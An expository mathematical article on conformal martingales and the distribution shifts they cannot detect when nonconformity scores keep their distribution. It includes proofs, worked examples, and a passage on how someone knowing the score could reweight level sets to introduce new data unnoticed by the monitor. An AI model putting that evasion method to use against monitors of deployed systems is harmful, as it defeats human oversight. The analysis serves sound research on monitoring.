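# Distribution shifts that conformal martingales cannot detect because the nonconformity scores do not change

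## What does a conformal martingale see of the data?

A conformal martingale is a statistical test that measures, after each new data point, the evidence against the assumption that the data's source has stayed the same. The test works as a betting game with imaginary money. From each data point, the user computes a number that would be pure noise if the source were stable, and bets that it is not noise. Large winnings are evidence of a change. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2003) introduced the method in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line*. On a collection of scanned handwritten digits, one of their martingales multiplied its starting capital by more than 10¹⁸.

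Conformal martingales are of practical interest mostly for prediction. A model trained on past data can be trusted only while new data resemble the old, so its operators want to know when that changes. Vovk (2019), in the review *Testing randomness*, mentions a Microsoft Azure module that uses conformal martingales to find anomalies in time series. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) extend conformal martingales in *WATCH*, a scheme for monitoring AI systems after deployment, and use hospital models that predict sepsis as an example.

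A conformal martingale reduces each data point to a single number, its nonconformity score, and bets using only the rank of that score among the earlier ones. If the source of the data changes but the distribution of the scores does not, the martingale has no expected gain, however drastic the change is in other respects.

### Exchangeability

Conformal martingales test the assumption of *exchangeability*. A sequence of random data points is exchangeable if its joint probability distribution stays the same under every reordering, so that, for example, (a, b, c) and (c, a, b) are equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although they are not independent, since the ace of spades cannot turn up twice. A stream whose source changes at the 500th point is not exchangeable, because early and late points have different distributions.

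Exchangeability is thus a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one source. The two are nearly equivalent for infinite streams, as Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retrain or not retrain*. By de Finetti's theorem, every exchangeable infinite sequence is a mixture of such draws, as if a source were picked at random and all the data then drawn independently from it. The difference remains for finite streams, but evidence against exchangeability is always also evidence against independent draws from one source.

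### From a data point to a p-value

A data point (x, y) consists of an input x and its label y. For a courier company, x might hold a delivery's distance, hour and van load, and y the minutes it took. A conformal martingale first turns the point into a *nonconformity score*, a number that is large when the point looks unusual. If a model predicts ŷ from x, the usual score is the absolute error, |y − ŷ|. A delivery that was predicted to take 40 minutes but took 71 has a score of 31.

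In classification, where y is one of a few classes, a common score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true class. An image of a seven to which the model gave 93% for "seven" has the score 0.07. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) uses the negative probability instead, which puts all data points in the same order. Both scores require the true label, so a delivery, for example, can enter the test only after the van has arrived. Other scores don't need the label. Vovk and colleagues also try one of these, the distance from x to the nearest input in the training set.

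A *fixed score* is a function that users choose before monitoring starts, typically by training the model on separate data, and do not retrain on the stream. Users can instead recompute all scores after each arrival, comparing every point with all the data so far. Vovk permits this if the computation ignores the order of the data, so that shuffling the points only shuffles their scores. In one of his examples, the score of a handwritten digit is its distance to the nearest image with the same label divided by its distance to the nearest image with a different label. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) develops a theory of undetectable shifts for fixed scores.

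Next comes the ranking. Write s₁, …, sₙ for the scores so far, the newest included. The *conformal p-value* of the newest data point is

pₙ = ( #{i ≤ n : sᵢ > sₙ} + θₙ · #{i ≤ n : sᵢ = sₙ} ) / n

Here #{…} stands for the number of scores that meet the condition, and θₙ is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The second count is at least 1, because the newest score equals itself. A score with k larger ones before it and no ties therefore receives a p-value between k/n and (k + 1)/n, and θₙ determines where in that interval it falls. An unusual point, with a score near the top, has a small p-value. (Some papers count the smaller scores instead, which reverses the direction and has no other effect here.)

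Only the score function is fixed. The set of scores used for comparison keeps growing with the stream. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that comparing every new point with the same calibration set would make the p-values depend on one another.

With the growing comparison set, if the data points are exchangeable, the p-values p₁, p₂, … are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The rest of the method depends on this theorem. Under exchangeability the newest score is equally likely to have any of the n ranks, and θₙ spreads each rank evenly over its own interval of width 1/n, so pₙ is uniform. It is also independent of the later p-values, because pₙ depends on which of the first n points came last, and reordering those n points does not change any later p-value.

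The theorem holds for any model. A poor predictor makes large errors, but when the data are exchangeable its errors are too, so their ranks are as random as the ranks of a good predictor's errors.

### Bets and wealth

The last step is the bet. Before she learns pₙ, the gambler chooses a *betting function* fₙ, which is never negative and integrates to one over the interval from 0 to 1. She may use all earlier p-values in choosing it. Then she multiplies her wealth by fₙ(pₙ). Starting from W₀ = 1, she has after n data points

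Wₙ = f₁(p₁) · f₂(p₂) · … · fₙ(pₙ)

Since no factor is negative, she never falls into debt. The game is fair if pₙ is uniform, because the expected factor then equals the integral of fₙ, which is one, and her expected wealth after the bet equals her wealth before it. A process with this property is called a martingale.

A simple family of bets is f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 1/2). It integrates to one for every ε and is nonnegative when ε is between −2 and 2, though most of the literature uses values between −1 and 1. With a negative ε, the gambler bets on small p-values, which means betting that scores have become larger. A positive ε is a bet that scores have become smaller, and ε = 0 is no bet. Since the direction of a change is usually unknown in advance, the *Simple Jumper*, a strategy of Vovk and colleagues, divides the capital equally between ε = −1, 0 and 1. Each share stays on its own bet, except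 that at every step the strategy pools 1% of the capital and divides it equally among the three again. The capital therefore concentrates on whichever bet has been winning and can still shift to another later.

How rich must she become before anyone should believe her? *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, settles this. If the data are exchangeable, then for any α between 0 and 1

P( Wₙ ≥ 1/α for some n ) ≤ α

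Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α. Because the game is fair, her expected wealth cannot exceed 1. Her wealth is never negative, so if she reached 1/α with probability greater than α, her expected wealth would exceed 1. The probability is therefore at most α. For α = 0.01, the alarm goes off at a wealth of 100, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds even if the user checks after every data point, whereas an ordinary significance test repeated daily would eventually reject a true hypothesis.

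Real changes can raise the wealth far beyond such thresholds. Vovk and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, to predict the quality grades of white wines. They ran the Simple Jumper on a stream of about 1,100 further white wines followed by 1,599 red ones, with the signed error y − ŷ as the score. The wealth began rising steeply soon after the first red wine and reached the order of 10⁷⁰.

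### Five deliveries

A stream of five invented deliveries shows the arithmetic. The gambler uses ε = −1 throughout, so each factor is 1.5 − p.

| Delivery | Score (minutes) | Rank from the top | θ | p-value | Factor | Wealth | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 144 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.850 | 16 |
| 3 | 25 | 1 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.105 | 625 |
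| 4 | 9 | 3 of 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.995 | 81 |
| 5 | 31 | 1 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.392 | 961 |

The fifth delivery took 71 minutes against a prediction of 40. No earlier score exceeds its score of 31, so its p-value is (0 + 0.50 · 1)/5 = 0.10, the factor is 1.40, and her wealth rises from 0.995 to 1.392. With ε = 1, the same stream would have left her with 0.531. If she had split her capital equally between ε = −1, 0 and 1 and left it there, she would have ended with 0.975, close to where she started. Five deliveries are too few to support a conclusion either way. With ε = −1 no factor can exceed 1.5, so even an unbroken run of record errors would need at least twelve data points to bring her wealth to 100.

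Squaring every score, as in the last column, leaves all the ranks unchanged, since 625 exceeds 144 just as 25 exceeds 12. With the same random numbers θ, the p-values and the wealth also stay exactly the same. The same is true of the logarithm or any other strictly increasing transformation. It also doesn't matter how far a record score exceeds the earlier ones. If the fifth van had taken two days, its score would have been 2,840 and its p-value still 0.10. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) proves in general that, for a batch of test points and with no tied scores, the p-values depend only on the ranks and have the same joint distribution for every exchangeable set of scores.

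Discarding this much of the data is necessary, because a gambler who kept all of it would have no fair bet to make. Suppose she bet directly on the next data point, multiplying her wealth by g(z) if the value z appeared. She is testing whether the source is stable, whatever it is, so the bet has to be fair for every possible source. One possible source always produces z, and under it the bet is fair only if g(z) = 1. The same holds for every other value, so her wealth could never change. Vovk states that, for the whole stream, the only processes that are martingales with respect to the full data under every exchangeable distribution are constants. Betting on ranks avoids this problem because their distribution under exchangeability is the same for all sources, so one betting function can be fair for all of them.

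### Three kinds of shift

The probability of a data point factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y), and distribution shifts are usually named according to which factor changes. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x), the distribution of labels given inputs, stays the same. In a sepsis example from Prinster and colleagues, a hospital's patients become younger on average, but the risk at each age does not change. A *concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), which would occur if a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children changed the risk at a given age.

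A *label shift* changes P(y), the frequency of each label, but not P(x | y). Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, uses the example of telling cold, flu and Covid-19 apart by their symptoms. An epidemic makes one of these diseases more common, but each disease still produces the same symptoms. A label shift generally changes P(y | x) too. During a flu epidemic, for example, the same fever is more likely to mean flu. Vovk reserves "concept shift" for a change in P(x | y), such as a new strain of flu with different symptoms, whereas most work on monitoring predictors uses it for a change in P(y | x).

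### A theorem in one direction

The theorem about p-values states that exchangeable data give independent uniform p-values. The converse is false, as Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) stresses in *Conformal Blindness*. A trivial counterexample uses a constant nonconformity score, which the definition allows (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026, *Betting on Moments*). Every data point then ties with every other, so the first count in the formula is 0, the second is n, and pₙ = θₙ. The gambler is betting on the output of a random number generator, so her prospects stay the same even if the hospital's patients grow younger or every white wine turns red.

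*Conformal Blindness* constructs a large shift that leaves the p-values uniform under a score that uses full knowledge of how labels depended on inputs before the change, rather than under a constant score that nobody would use for monitoring. Large martingale wealth is therefore evidence against exchangeability, but modest wealth is expected if the source is stable, if the chosen bets fail to exploit a change, or if a change does not affect the distribution of the p-values.

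## When exactly is a shift invisible?

If the conformal p-values stay independent and uniform after the data source changes, no bet on them has an expected gain. Let A be the score function, Q₀ the source before the change and Q₁ the source after it. Hallberg Szabadváry's *Conformal Blindness* calls the pair (Q₀, Q₁) *A-cryptic* if the p-values computed from A remain independent and uniform when the source switches from Q₀ to Q₁. Such a switch is an *invisible shift*. A pair that is cryptic for one score can be easy to tell apart with another.

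This definition is awkward to check directly, because each p-value depends on the whole stream before it. Hallberg Szabadváry therefore gives a sufficient condition that concerns only single data points. A pair is A-cryptic if the score has the same distribution under both sources:

Q₀( A(z) ≤ t ) = Q₁( A(z) ≤ t ) for every number t

Suppose a courier's vans used to arrive at the predicted time or 10 minutes late, with equal probability, and those that would have been late now arrive 10 minutes early. The absolute error is still 0 or 10 minutes with equal probability, so the condition holds.

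### Equal score distributions are sufficient

*Conformal Blindness* states the condition without proof. In the later *Information-Geometric Blind Spots*, Hallberg Szabadváry proves it for independent data points and a fixed score. The points may even come from different distributions, as long as the score has the same distribution under each of them.

Since A is fixed, the score of a data point depends on that point alone. Independent points therefore have independent scores, and by assumption these scores share one distribution. This makes the scores exchangeable, even though the data points are not. If we treat the scores as the data and let each number be its own score, the p-values do not change, because their formula uses only the scores. The theorem that exchangeable data give independent uniform p-values then applies to the scores, which completes the proof.

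The argument also holds if the source alternates, drifts gradually or changes with every data point, as long as every source has the same score distribution as Q₀. Hallberg Szabadváry calls the set of all such sources the A-equivalence class of Q₀.

Every bet after the shift is therefore as fair to the gambler as it was before. Her wealth remains a martingale, so Ville's inequality holds for the entire stream, including the change. The inequality normally limits false alarms, but here it also limits detection. However large the shift, the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most α. This bound holds for any betting functions and any length of stream, even if the gambler knows Q₀, Q₁ and the exact time of the change. Collecting more data cannot raise the probability of detection above α.

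Changing the alarm rule does not help either. The p-values have the same joint distribution with and without the shift, so anything computed from them does too. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) discusses the CUSUM rule, which raises an alarm when the wealth reaches γ times its lowest earlier value. If nothing changes, a CUSUM monitor runs for an average of at least γ data points before its first alarm. If that average is finite, a false alarm is certain to come eventually. A CUSUM monitor may well raise an alarm some time after an invisible shift, but the shift does not make the alarm come sooner, and an operator who investigated it and found the change would have done so by chance.

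### The condition is also necessary

Hallberg Szabadváry adds that the converse holds for independent data, but omits the proof as beyond the scope of a short paper. The following proof is not from the literature, although the results it uses are. It assumes a fixed score, no tied scores and an endless stream.

Let the first m data points come from Q₀ and all later ones from Q₁. Let F₀(t) be the probability that a score from Q₀ is at most t, and define F₁(t) in the same way for Q₁. We claim that if all the p-values are independent and uniform, then F₀ = F₁.

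Without ties, each rank has its own interval of p-values, so a p-value determines the rank of its score. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the ranks are independent too, and the rank of the nth score is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n.

These ranks determine the ordering of all the scores. For example, if the scores of five deliveries rank 1st, 2nd, 1st, 3rd and 1st among those so far as they arrive, inserting each delivery's number at its rank gives the lists 1, then 1-2, then 3-1-2, then 3-1-4-2 and finally 5-3-1-4-2, ordered from largest score to smallest. A different sequence of ranks would give a different order. There are 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 = 120 possible sequences of ranks, one for each ordering, and because the ranks are independent, each has probability 1/120. In general, each of the n! orderings of n scores has probability 1/n!.

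van Meer and Koning (2025), in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, use this one-to-one correspondence to monitor whether a policy has had an effect. The implication in the other direction, from exchangeable scores to equally likely orderings, is a standard result, which Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, places at the core of conformal prediction. *A Rank-Based Sequential Test of Independence* (2023) credits the independence of the ranks to a 1963 theorem by Barndorff-Nielsen.

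The first score, s₁, comes from Q₀. If all orderings of the stream are equally likely, then s₁ is equally likely to have any of the N + 1 possible ranks when it is ordered together with N scores from after the change. As N grows, the share of post-change scores at or below s₁ approaches F₁(s₁), by the law of large numbers. Because the rank is uniform for every N, the distribution of this share also approaches the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so F₁(s₁) must be uniform.

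It remains to compare the two distributions at an arbitrary number t. If F₁(s₁) < F₁(t), then s₁ < t. And if s₁ ≤ t, then F₁(s₁) ≤ F₁(t). Therefore

F₁(t) = P( F₁(s₁) < F₁(t) ) ≤ P( s₁ ≤ t ) ≤ P( F₁(s₁) ≤ F₁(t) ) = F₁(t)

The first and last equalities hold because F₁(s₁) is uniform. The probability in the middle is F₀(t), so F₀(t) = F₁(t) for every t. Therefore, for independent data and a fixed score without ties, a shift is invisible exactly when the score has the same distribution before and after the shift.

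The proof needs the endless stream because in a short one, the p-values can be independent and uniform even if the score distributions differ. Suppose the score is the signed error of a prediction, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 10 minutes before the change and 20 minutes after it. In a stream of one old and one new score, the new score is larger with probability 1/2, as it would be without a change, so the two p-values are independent and uniform. If a second new score follows, the old score lies between the two new ones with probability of about 0.44 instead of 1/3, so the p-values are no longer independent and uniform.

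In *A Family of Exact Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions*, Saad, Freer and colleagues (2019) rank one draw from a discrete distribution q among m draws from a discrete distribution p. They prove that if q and p differ, the rank becomes non-uniform at some m and stays non-uniform for every larger m. In one of their simulations, with two symmetric distributions, ranks with m = 1 could not detect the difference. Ranks with m = 3 did about as well as two standard tests, and ranks with m = 30 did best.

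The same theorem extends the converse to many scores with ties, such as errors rounded to the minute. Each score gets its own random number, and when two scores tie, the one with the larger number ranks higher. *A Rank-Based Sequential Test of Independence* shows that ranks with this tie-breaking behave like ranks randomised the way conformal p-values are. All orderings of the pairs of score and random number are then equally likely, and for scores with finitely or countably many values, the theorem of Saad and colleagues completes the argument. The method of breaking ties matters because if every score is the same and a separate coin flip settles each tie between the newest score and an earlier one, the newest score ranks above about half of the earlier ones, so its rank concentrates near the middle.

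### Dependent scores

Both directions assume independent data. Without independence, a shift can be visible although every single score keeps its old distribution.

Suppose that the scores before the change are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. After the change they arrive in mirrored pairs, each made up of a fresh uniform score u followed by 1 − u. Each score is still uniform. If the change follows a long stable period, a score s has a p-value of about 1 − s, so the p-values also come in pairs, p and then about 1 − p, and a histogram of them would be flat.

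A gambler who bets the same ε on every p-value loses money on this stream. Over one pair, her wealth changes by a factor of about

(1 + ε(p − 1/2)) · (1 − ε(p − 1/2)) = 1 − ε²(p − 1/2)²

which is never more than 1. But the rules allow her to look at earlier p-values before she bets. She can sit out the first half of each pair and then choose ε = 2 if the last p-value was below 1/2 and ε = −2 if it was above. Her factor is now about 1 + 2|p − 1/2|, which is never less than 1, and in the long run her wealth grows by a factor of about 1.47 per pair. Twelve pairs or so take her from 1 to 100.

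Without ties, the p-values are independent and uniform exactly when all orderings of the scores are equally likely. This can remain true even if a change alters the distribution of single scores or makes the scores dependent. Exchangeability of the score sequence is enough to make all orderings equally likely. If a badly set clock adds the same random number of minutes to every score from the first delivery on, the scores become dependent, but their ranks stay the same. If the clock goes wrong only halfway through, the later scores all shift relative to the earlier ones, and the gambler can bet on that difference.

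Strictly speaking, a shift can be invisible even if the scores are not exchangeable. Suppose exchangeable scores lie between 0 and 1, and 100 is added to all of them whenever the first exceeds the second. The sequence is no longer exchangeable, because a first score above 100 now implies a smaller second one, but the ranks are unchanged. Such cases are contrived, so in practice the condition to check is that the whole sequence of scores remains exchangeable across the change, not just that each score keeps the same distribution.

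Hallberg Szabadváry names the independence assumption as a limitation and leaves dependent data to an extended version of the paper. Real streams often violate the assumption. For example, a snowstorm delays every van on the same afternoon. Such dependence can set off an alarm even though no lasting change has occurred. Van Meer and Koning find that strong dependence between successive observations distorts the false-alarm rate of their rank tests, and they reduce the problem by grouping consecutive observations into blocks.

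### Scores retrained on the stream

The sufficiency proof assumes that each data point's score depends only on that point. If the user recomputes all scores after each new point, every score depends on all the data so far, and the proof no longer applies. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry conjectures that a shift is harder to hide when the scores are retrained, because data from after the change keep altering the scores and may upset the balance that an invisible shift depends on. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this hypothesis "speculative". *Information-Geometric Blind Spots* adds only that retraining turns the blind spot into what Hallberg Szabadváry calls a "moving target".

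Retraining does not help detect some shifts when engineers retrain only the last layer of a neural network and keep the rest frozen, as they often do. Let h(z) be everything the retrained layer receives about a data point z, including its label, and suppose that a shift leaves the distribution of h(z) unchanged. If the data are independent, the values h(z₁), h(z₂), … are independent draws from one distribution, and therefore exchangeable. The p-value theorem also covers retrained scores, as long as they do not depend on the order of the data. The p-values therefore remain independent and uniform, and the shift is exactly invisible no matter how often the engineers retrain the last layer.

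A shift can also be nearly invisible when the score has no frozen part. Suppose each data point is how many hours late a van is, negative if the van is early. The score is the point's distance from the running mean, the average of all data points so far, and the user recomputes every point's score after each arrival. Before the change, the data point is E − 1, where E follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, a common model of waiting times. No van is ever more than an hour early, but 13.5% are more than an hour late. After the change, the data point is the mirror image, 1 − E, so no van is more than an hour late and 13.5% are more than an hour early.

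Anyone looking at the raw data would know that something had changed when the first van came more than an hour early, which takes about seven deliveries on average. The distribution of the scores barely changes. Both sources have mean 0, so the running mean settles near 0 and stays there, and the distance from 0 has exactly the same distribution under both because |E − 1| = |1 − E|.

The shift is slightly visible because the running mean is never exactly 0. After 10,000 deliveries, it is typically about 0.01 from 0. If it is +0.01, the old distribution's sharp edge, at one hour early, is 1.01 from the running mean, and the new distribution's edge, at one hour late, is 0.99 from it. Deliveries with scores between 0.99 and 1.01 make up 2.2% of the old distribution but only 0.27% of the new one. As a result, p-values between about 0.133 and 0.155 become rare, and all others become about 2% more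 frequent.

Whether the gambler profits from this depends on her bets. The average p-value rises only from 0.5 to 0.507, and with ε = 1 or ε = −1, the two active bets of the Simple Jumper, her wealth still shrinks in the long run. If she knew which narrow interval to avoid, her wealth could grow from 1 to 100 in roughly 300 deliveries. Vovk describes a strategy that sorts past p-values into bins and bets more on the fuller ones. With ten bins, the number he uses on one dataset, the best possible growth rate is about a seventh of what she could achieve by knowing the interval, even before counting what she loses while learning which bins are full. The sharp edge of the exponential distribution causes most of the trace. If the source had a smooth density, the best growth rate after n deliveries would shrink in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n.

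Retraining does help when the score is trained to distinguish new data from old. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas build monitors whose scores are updated from the stream, and prove that these detect a change between any two sources whose KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, is positive and finite. If the change comes after a large number T of data points, the delay is about log T divided by that divergence. They also show that the likelihood ratio, the density of the new source divided by that of the old, is the only kind of score that keeps all the information in the raw data. A retrained score can match their delay only if it is trained to distinguish the new data from the old. A running mean pools the two and estimates only their common centre, which does not move in the van example.

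## Which shifts leave a given score's distribution unchanged?

With a fixed score and independent data, a shift is invisible exactly when it leaves the distribution of the score unchanged. Many shifts do. Suppose a courier's vans always arrive either 5 or 20 minutes away from the predicted time, early or late, and the score is the absolute error:

| Delivery | Score | Probability before | Probability after | Share of its score before | Share of its score after |
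|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes early | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 minutes late | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 20 minutes early | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 minutes late | 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% | 60% |

The score is 5 with probability 0.5 and 20 with probability 0.5, before and after the change. A conformal martingale that uses this score therefore cannot detect the shift, although the share of late deliveries rises from 30% to 70%. The *total variation distance* between two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here it is 0.4, which is the difference in the probability that the van is late.

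A *level set* consists of all data points with the same score. The table has two level sets, each with two kinds of delivery. The change moves probability within each level set but not between the two.

Suppose there are m kinds of case and k score values. A shift is a list of m changes in probability. It is invisible only if the changes sum to zero within each level set, which gives k independent equations and leaves m − k independent directions. The table has 4 − 2 = 2 such directions, because probability can move between early and late at 5 minutes and, separately, at 20 minutes. All shifts together have m − 1 independent directions, because the probabilities must sum to one. With a hundred kinds of delivery and ten score values, 90 of the 99 directions are invisible.

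### Drawing the score first

The same description works when the data are continuous. Any source can be simulated by first drawing a score from the source's score distribution, then drawing a data point from the level set of that score. A shift is invisible exactly when it changes only the second step.

Conditioning on a continuous score takes some care, because a single value such as 10.37 minutes has probability zero, and the usual formula for a conditional probability would divide by zero. Chang and Pollard (1997), in *Conditioning as Disintegration*, study conditional distributions that concentrate on the level sets of a statistic. Hallberg Szabadváry uses their theorem to show that every source on an ordinary data space splits into a score distribution and one distribution per level set, and that the split is unique except on a set of scores with probability zero.

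Level sets can be large. If the score is the absolute error of a predicted delivery time, the level set at 10 minutes contains every delivery that was 10 minutes early or late, regardless of distance, hour or van load. The second step could draw only night deliveries, or only deliveries to one village, without changing the distribution of scores.

The new data need not resemble the old for their scores to have nearly the same distribution. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 92.6% accuracy. The score of an image was the highest probability that the classifier gave to any digit. For each digit in the test stream, Hallberg Szabadváry found the five handwritten letters with the closest scores and picked one at random. A conformal martingale did not detect the change from digits to these letters. When the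 letters were not selected this way, its wealth grew exponentially. The matched scores are very close but not identical, so the shift is only nearly invisible. An exact match would need a letter for every score that a digit can have.

### What "orthogonal to the score" means

If the new source produces only kinds of data that the old one could also produce, its density can be written as the old density times a factor:

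q₁(z) = (1 + h(z)) · q₀(z)

The function h gives the relative change in probability at each data point z. Points with h(z) = 0.5 become 50% more frequent, and points with h(z) = −1 disappear. The shift is invisible if and only if the average of h, weighted by the old probabilities, is zero on every level set of the score.

In the table, h is −0.75 for vans 5 minutes early and 3 for vans 5 minutes late. Their shares are 80% and 20%, so the average of h is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. At 20 minutes, h is −1/3 for early vans and 0.5 for late ones. Their shares are 60% and 40%, so the average is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

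The general proof is short. Let g be any bounded function of the score. Its expected value changes by

E₁[ g(A(Z)) ] − E₀[ g(A(Z)) ] = E₀[ h(Z) · g(A(Z)) ]

where E₀ and E₁ are expectations under the old and the new source. The score distribution stays the same exactly when the left side is zero for every g. The right side is zero for every g exactly when h averages to zero on (almost) every level set. If g is 1 for scores up to t and 0 above, the left side is the change in the probability of a score of at most t.

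Two functions are orthogonal if the average of their product is zero. A shift is therefore invisible exactly when its h is orthogonal to *every* function of the score. If h is orthogonal only to the score itself, the average score stays the same, but the rest of the score's distribution can change. Suppose the errors used to be 0, 10 or 20 minutes with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and are now 0 or 20 minutes with equal probability. The average is still 10, but a gambler can profit from the missing middle ranks.

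Most shifts are only partly visible in the scores. Suppose the four probabilities in the table change from 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.05, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45. The average of h is now −0.5 on the first level set and 0.5 on the second, so scores of 5 become half as frequent and scores of 20 become 50% more frequent. A bet on the scores can exploit only these two averages, because the variation of h around its average within each level set does not affect the scores' distribution.

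To remove the visible part, one can double the first two probabilities, which brings the total for a score of 5 back to 0.5, and multiply the other two by 2/3. This gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, the "after" column of the table. Hallberg Szabadváry proves that this kind of reweighting always gives the invisible source closest to the intended one, as measured by KL divergence, provided the divergence between the two score distributions is finite. In a formula, if t is the density of the intended source, the density of the closest invisible source is

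q*(z) = t(z) · p_S(A(z)) / t_S(A(z))

where p_S and t_S are the densities of the score under the old and the intended source. Someone who wants to introduce particular data unnoticed can therefore keep their distribution within each level set and adjust only how often each level set occurs.

The KL divergence of the intended source from the old one is 0.40 nats per delivery when computed on the deliveries and 0.13 when computed on their scores. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the divergence computed on scores never exceeds the one computed on deliveries. If the divergence on deliveries is finite, the two are equal only if the likelihood ratio, 1 + h, is constant on each level set of the score. Such a shift is fully visible in the scores. For an invisible shift, 1 + h averages to one on every level set.

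### When an invisible shift exists

Hallberg Szabadváry leaves two questions open in *Conformal Blindness*: which scores allow invisible shifts, and which combinations of a score and an initial source have a suitable second source. The second question matters if an attacker knows the score and the initial source and wants to evade the monitor. Hallberg Szabadváry has since announced a fuller characterisation in an extended version of *Information-Geometric Blind Spots*. For fixed scores, the level sets are enough to answer both questions. The following answers are not from the literature.

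Some shift leaves the score's distribution unchanged exactly when the score is not one-to-one. If two different data points have the same score, a source that always produces one of them can change to a source that always produces the other without changing the score distribution. If no two data points have the same score, the score distribution determines the data distribution, so every shift changes the score distribution.

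For the second question, suppose first that the new source may only change the frequencies of data that already occur. An invisible shift then exists unless the score is one-to-one on almost all the data, meaning on a set of data points with probability one. If it is not, knowing the score does not always settle what the data point is. There must then be some event E, such as "the van is late", whose probability given the score is strictly between 0 and 1 for a range of scores that occurs with positive probability. Set

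h(z) = 1_E(z) − Q₀( E | A(z) )

where 1_E(z) is 1 if z belongs to E and 0 otherwise. This h lies between −1 and 1, so 1 + h is never negative. It averages to zero on every level set, and it is not zero everywhere, so it defines an invisible shift. In the table, with E as "the van is late", it changes the four probabilities to 0.32, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.32.

If a shift can introduce new kinds of data, even more sources have invisible shifts. Suppose each data point is a signed error and the vans are always late, by varying amounts. The absolute error is one-to-one on these data, so any change in how often each delay occurs will change the distribution of scores. But if every van starts to arrive early by as much as it used to be late, the distribution of scores stays the same. In general, an invisible shift from a given source exists if and only if, with positive probability, a data point from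 that source has the same score as some other possible data point.

### Forests and neural networks

A decision tree divides the inputs into finitely many boxes and gives every input in a box the same prediction. A random forest averages its trees, so its prediction is also constant over small boxes. If the score is 1 minus the predicted probability of the true class, it takes only finitely many values. On continuous data, infinitely many data points must share at least one of these values, so the score cannot be one-to-one. If the forest predicts a number, such as a delivery time, the absolute error can take a continuum of values, but two deliveries in the same box that took equally long still get the same score. In both cases, as long as the data have a density, meaning that their probability is spread over a volume and does not sit on single points or curves, some shift changes the distribution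 of the data without changing the distribution of the score.

Ordinary neural networks do not have such boxes, but their scores are continuous, and a continuous score cannot be one-to-one when data points have two or more continuous coordinates. If one point scores below 10 and another above 10, infinitely many paths connect them that meet only at their ends. The score changes continuously along each path, so it equals 10 somewhere on each. The same argument applies to every score between the lowest and the highest, so infinitely many possible data points share each of these scores. An invisible shift therefore exists from any source with a density.

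This argument doesn't guarantee that the other data points ever occur. For images, they might be meaningless noise. We need the *coarea formula* from geometry to show that changing the frequencies of existing data is enough. The formula applies to scores that are *locally Lipschitz*, which means that near any data point, the score changes by at most a constant times the change in the data. The standard building blocks of neural networks have this property.

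When data fill a region, many data points share a score. The region can be divided into level sets, which are surfaces in three dimensions. The coarea formula relates the region's volume, weighted by how steep the score is at each point, to the total area of these surfaces. If the score were one-to-one on almost all the data, nearly every level set would contain at most one data point apart from a part of zero area, so its area would be zero. The weighted volume would then also be zero, so the score's slope would have to be zero almost everywhere in the region. But the score would then be constant there, which contradicts the assumption that it is one-to-one.

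The argument needs the data to fill some region, however small, and a density alone does not ensure this. In the pure mathematics paper *On the weak Sard property*, Dribas, Golovnev and Gusev (2025) construct a function on a square that can serve as a counterexample. They divide the square into four smaller ones separated by thin gaps, then divide each of those the same way, and so on forever. The points that never fall into a gap make up about 13% of the square's area but do not fill any region. The function has a continuous gradient, which is zero at all of these points. Its value at each of them encodes, digit by digit in base 4, which of the four squares contains the point at each stage. If this function is the score and the data are spread evenly over these points, the data have a density, but the score is still one-to-one on almost all of the points.

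By the argument about paths, an invisible shift exists even with this score if the new data may fall into the gaps. The exception also depends on a score with infinitely fine structure. Many networks use units that replace negative numbers with zero and are otherwise linear, so their scores are made of finitely many smooth pieces. On each piece, the score is either constant or has a nonzero slope almost everywhere. For such networks, an invisible shift exists whenever the data have a density in two or more dimensions. The same holds for networks built from analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes the exponential.

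The level sets of trained networks also contain recognisable images. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* that a level set has only one dimension fewer than the data if the slope of the score is nowhere zero on it. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, that leaves 783 of 784 dimensions. They started from a photograph of a goose and moved it step by step towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier, always roughly at right angles to the direction in which the classifier's confidence changes fastest. The final image looked like the terrier, but the classifier still labelled it a goose with very high confidence. The same procedure worked for all pairs among five images from different classes. These images are artificial and the classifier's confidence is only approximately constant across them, whereas the letters in Hallberg Szabadváry's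 experiment were ordinary handwriting.

### Text and other discrete data

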